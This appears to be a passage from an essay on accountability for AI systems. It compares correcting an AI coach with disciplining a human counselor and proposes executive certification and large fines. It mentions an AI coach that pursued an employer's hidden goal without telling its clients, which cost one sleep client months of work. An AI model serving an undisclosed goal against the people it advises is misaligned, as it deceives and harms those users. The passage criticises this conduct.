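An order to correct an AI coach can take effect for every user overnight, while disciplining one counselor does nothing about the next. But the order can't give the sleep client back the months she has already worked, and it may not deter people much. A counselor who loses her license loses her career, but the manager who agreed to the employer's goal and the engineer who wrote it into the instructions can keep their jobs after the company pays its fine.

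The risk would be more personal if a named executive had to certify, for each version of the coach, that clients have been told every goal in its instructions. American chief executives already have to certify their companies' financial reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. The company's fine could be a multiple of the value of the employer's contract, so that selling a hidden goal would lose money whenever it was discovered.
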